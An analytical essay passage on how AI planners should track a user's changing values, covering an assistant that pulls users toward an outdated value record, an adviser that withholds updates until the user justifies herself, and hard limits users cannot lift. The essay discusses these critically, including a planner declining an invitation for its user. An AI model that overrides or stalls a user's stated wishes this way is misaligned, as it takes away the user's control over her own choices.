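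A planner that only maximised the average would bring back the problem of influence, because a later self who is easy to please raises the average. Pettigrew describes a case where an activist can either make her society less oppressive or learn to approve of the oppression. If her three selves get equal weight, learning to approve gives the higher average as long as the last self comes to like the oppression enough. This is another reason he gives less weight to selves with distant values. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Pettigrew's averaging to AI systems that let people change their goals, and proposes penalising what he calls "utility sweetening".

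### A record that holds its user back

So far the planner has only had to decide how closely to follow a user's values as they change at their own pace, but an assistant can also slow that change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, models this effect. In the model, everyone has an assistant that keeps a record of its user's values and, through conversation, pulls her back towards that record.

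Let $V$ be the person's values, $M$ the assistant's record of them, and $E$ the values that best fit her current circumstances. Without social influence, her values and the record change at the rates

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

Here $w$ is how quickly she adapts to her circumstances, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its record, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the record catches up with her. (None of these letters has its earlier meaning.)

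Suppose her circumstances change at a steady speed $v$. Eventually her values and the record move at that speed too, with constant gaps between them. The record moves at speed $v$ only if $\lambda(V-M) = v$, so it trails her by $v/\lambda$. It therefore drags her back at a rate of $\alpha v/\lambda$. To keep moving at $v$ despite this, she needs $w(E-V) = v + \alpha v/\lambda$. Her lag behind her circumstances is therefore

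$$E - V = \frac{v\,(1 + \alpha/\lambda)}{w}$$

With $v = 0.01$, $w = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the lag is 0.5. Without the pull it would be 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues derive the same formula. By their formula for the record, the record trails her circumstances by 0.7. They also prove that the total error always grows with $\alpha$, so within the model any constant pull adds error.

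The researchers simulated 1,000 people with assistants, adding random variation and social influence. Each person had values on 60 dimensions, and most runs lasted 10,000 steps. Stronger pulls left people further from $E$ and worse off by the model's measure. The researchers also shifted $E$ suddenly by 0.8 and measured how long average utility took to return to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer with a stronger pull, and much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1.

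After a larger shift of 1.5, people with $\alpha$ at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with $\alpha$ at 0.5 stayed far from $E$ for the rest of the run. The second group kept using their assistants heavily because people in the model judge an assistant by how well it matches them, not their circumstances. The stability proof by Tomašev and colleagues implies that this group would recover if nothing else changed, so calling it trapped, as they do, is too strong. With the paper's default settings, the group's distance from $E$ would eventually halve about every 89 steps, compared with 32 for the other group, but the run ended 120 steps after the shift.

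The record in these simulations can move any distance, given time. A hard limit would do more harm in the same equations. Once the record stops at the limit, the person moves at only $w/(w+\alpha)$ of the speed of her circumstances, or a third with the numbers above, and her lag grows as long as her circumstances keep changing. This is a serious argument against a limit that nobody ever re-centres, but it depends on the assistant's influence. If $\alpha$ is zero, a limit affects what the planner proposes but not what its user values. Tomašev and colleagues chose their values of $\alpha$ rather than estimating them from real users.

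The larger problem is how the model measures utility. A person does well to the extent that her values, or the record on which her assistant acts, are close to $E$, so $E$ is right by definition. A baby moves $E$ for the planner's user, and she would want to follow it. A job where everyone drinks until midnight also moves $E$, as does a video service that gets better at keeping her watching. Slow adaptation is a loss in the model in all three cases, but the lag of 0.5 protects her in the last two. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the erosion of human rights as a case where attachment to old values might help.

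The same problem affects their remedy, which is to weaken the pull and update the record faster whenever a person's values no longer match $E$. In their simulation, this worked well after a sudden shift. Weakening the pull alone did not, because the outdated record later pulled the person back. But an assistant would have to know $E$ to do this, and the planner can't tell whether her circumstances call for more television.

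### An excuse or a change of mind

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. A personalised AI adviser can "drop anchor" and preserve the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she now professes. Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, imagines an adviser with one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, whose advice aims to close the gap. One day it reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideal, and she replies that the ideal isn't hers. There are three possible explanations:

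- The adviser's models were wrong about her.
- She has really changed.
- She still holds the value but disowns it, because she has given in to temptation or doesn't know herself well.

"I never believed that" suggests the first explanation and "I no longer believe that" the second, but someone making excuses might say either.

Two of Pettigrew's cases show how little we can learn from a request alone about whether someone's values have changed. Bill, a lifelong atheist who is proud of facing death without religion, becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She is then fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest too. Pettigrew thinks that Bill is tempted to act against values he still holds, while Brenda has changed hers. That seems right, but only because we know what happened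 before each of them asked.

Lang proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user both give reasons and can challenge each other's. The adviser might ask the user what she was thinking when she rejected its suggestion, or whether earlier goals had also seemed too demanding before she met them. It starts by supporting the values she endorses on reflection, but she can persuade it to drop them. The adviser demands more justification for a change that is abrupt, large and poorly explained, and keeps its models as they are if the conversation settles nothing. If she feels she has betrayed herself, that is some evidence of a lapse, while feeling distant from the old ideal is some evidence of real change.

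Lang recognises that such feelings can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he has absorbed the values of a slave-owning society, but he is right to help. A user who feels guilty about skipping the gym may be falling short of her own ideal or only of her sister's.

For the evening planner, this conversation would be a big improvement on counting evenings. Requiring the user to justify a change is harder to accept. Lang says the adviser wouldn't veto anything but would refuse to revise its models without supporting reasons. For a user who has asked for fewer gym sessions and keeps getting them, that refusal is a veto, though giving reasons could overturn it. The requirement also favours articulate people. The adviser might accept a fluent excuse but reject a request from someone who has stopped caring and can't say why, and Lang acknowledges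 that the question "why?" sometimes has no answer.

The conversation might also change what the user thinks. Lang warns that people may believe an adviser that seems to know them better than they know themselves, and that this belief can become self-fulfilling. The planner could still ask Lang's questions without making the user prove her case, then do as she says once she has answered.

### Limits she can lift

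Whether a hard limit protects autonomy or preserves mistakes depends largely on what it restrains and whether the user can lift it. If the limit applies only to inference, the planner may not infer from how the user spends her evenings that her weight on health is below 0.4. She can still tell the planner that it is lower at any time, and she can watch television whenever she likes.

If the user can lift this limit at once, it satisfies the argument from authorship, because only she can repeal it. It also preserves far fewer mistakes than the critics fear. A carelessly chosen value, such as 0.5, lasts only until she notices and changes it, and a periodic review would help her notice. Mistakes can also happen without the limit, since a planner that follows her log can treat months of lapses as her values.

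The weakness of an instant release is that she can use it at nine in the evening. A short delay helps. Suppose that, when her priorities haven't changed, she still feels like lowering the weight on one evening in 20. Suppose also that a real change is equally likely at any time of year, and that her mood on one evening doesn't affect her mood three days later:

| When she can lift the limit | Lapses that lower the weight, per year | Evenings of unsuitable plans after a real change |
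| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 18 | 0 |
| After three days, if she still wants to | 1 | 3 |
| Only at the end of the year | 0 | 183 on average |

A three-day delay prevents nearly all of the lapses with very little downside. It protects her less if her lapses come in bad weeks, because she might confirm the change in the same mood. A longer delay would then be better, as long as she could still make an exception for a single evening.

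A limit that the planner's user can't lift needs a much stronger justification. Such a limit is easiest to defend when the preference it blocks will soon reverse. The ropes held Ulysses only until the ship had passed the Sirens, and he had no wish to join them afterwards. Similarly, in Pettigrew's example of temptation, by half past one the person on social media again wishes that he had spent only five minutes there. The user's television evenings fit this pattern if she regrets them the next morning, but probably not if she has gone a year without regretting them.

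Some people think an earlier self may bind a later one, even if the later self never comes to agree. Pettigrew retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who signs away his future estates to the peasants. He makes his wife promise never to let him undo it, even if he begs her to when he is older. Parfit thought she should keep the promise. But much of this intuition may come from the harm to others if she broke it, since the peasants would lose their land, just as the charity would lose Fernando's money. The weight on health mostly affects the user herself. A binding limit would be easier to justify for the weight on family, if she had promised her children she would be home for dinner.

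Lang adds that a user cannot coherently use personalisation to submit to a dictatorial assistant, meaning one that disregards her perspective. Lang compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that selling oneself into slavery defeats its own purpose. A fixed minimum for health comes nowhere near making an assistant dictatorial, but running most of a user's life under limits she couldn't lift might.

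A planner that locks the video app at ten removes an option, as the savings models recommend when temptation is strong. Many theorists of autonomy hold that removing an option someone would have taken makes her less autonomous. Pettigrew calls this the Binding Problem. The lock reduces autonomy if autonomy belongs to the self who wants to watch at half past ten, but if it belongs to the whole person, the lock may be one of the ways she runs her own life. Pettigrew leaves the question open, so designers should be cautious. Three weights on a settings page are too little to justify a lock. An instruction such as "Lock the video app after ten on weekdays until June" is a better basis, because the user has named the temptation, the remedy and the end date.

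The two kinds of limit are harder to distinguish when an assistant acts for its user. Suppose a friend invites the user to a film, and the planner, with its weight on entertainment capped at 0.3, ranks the gym higher and declines for her. The limit was supposed to restrain only what the planner infers, but it has also determined what she does. To prevent this, the planner would have to show her the invitation before replying.
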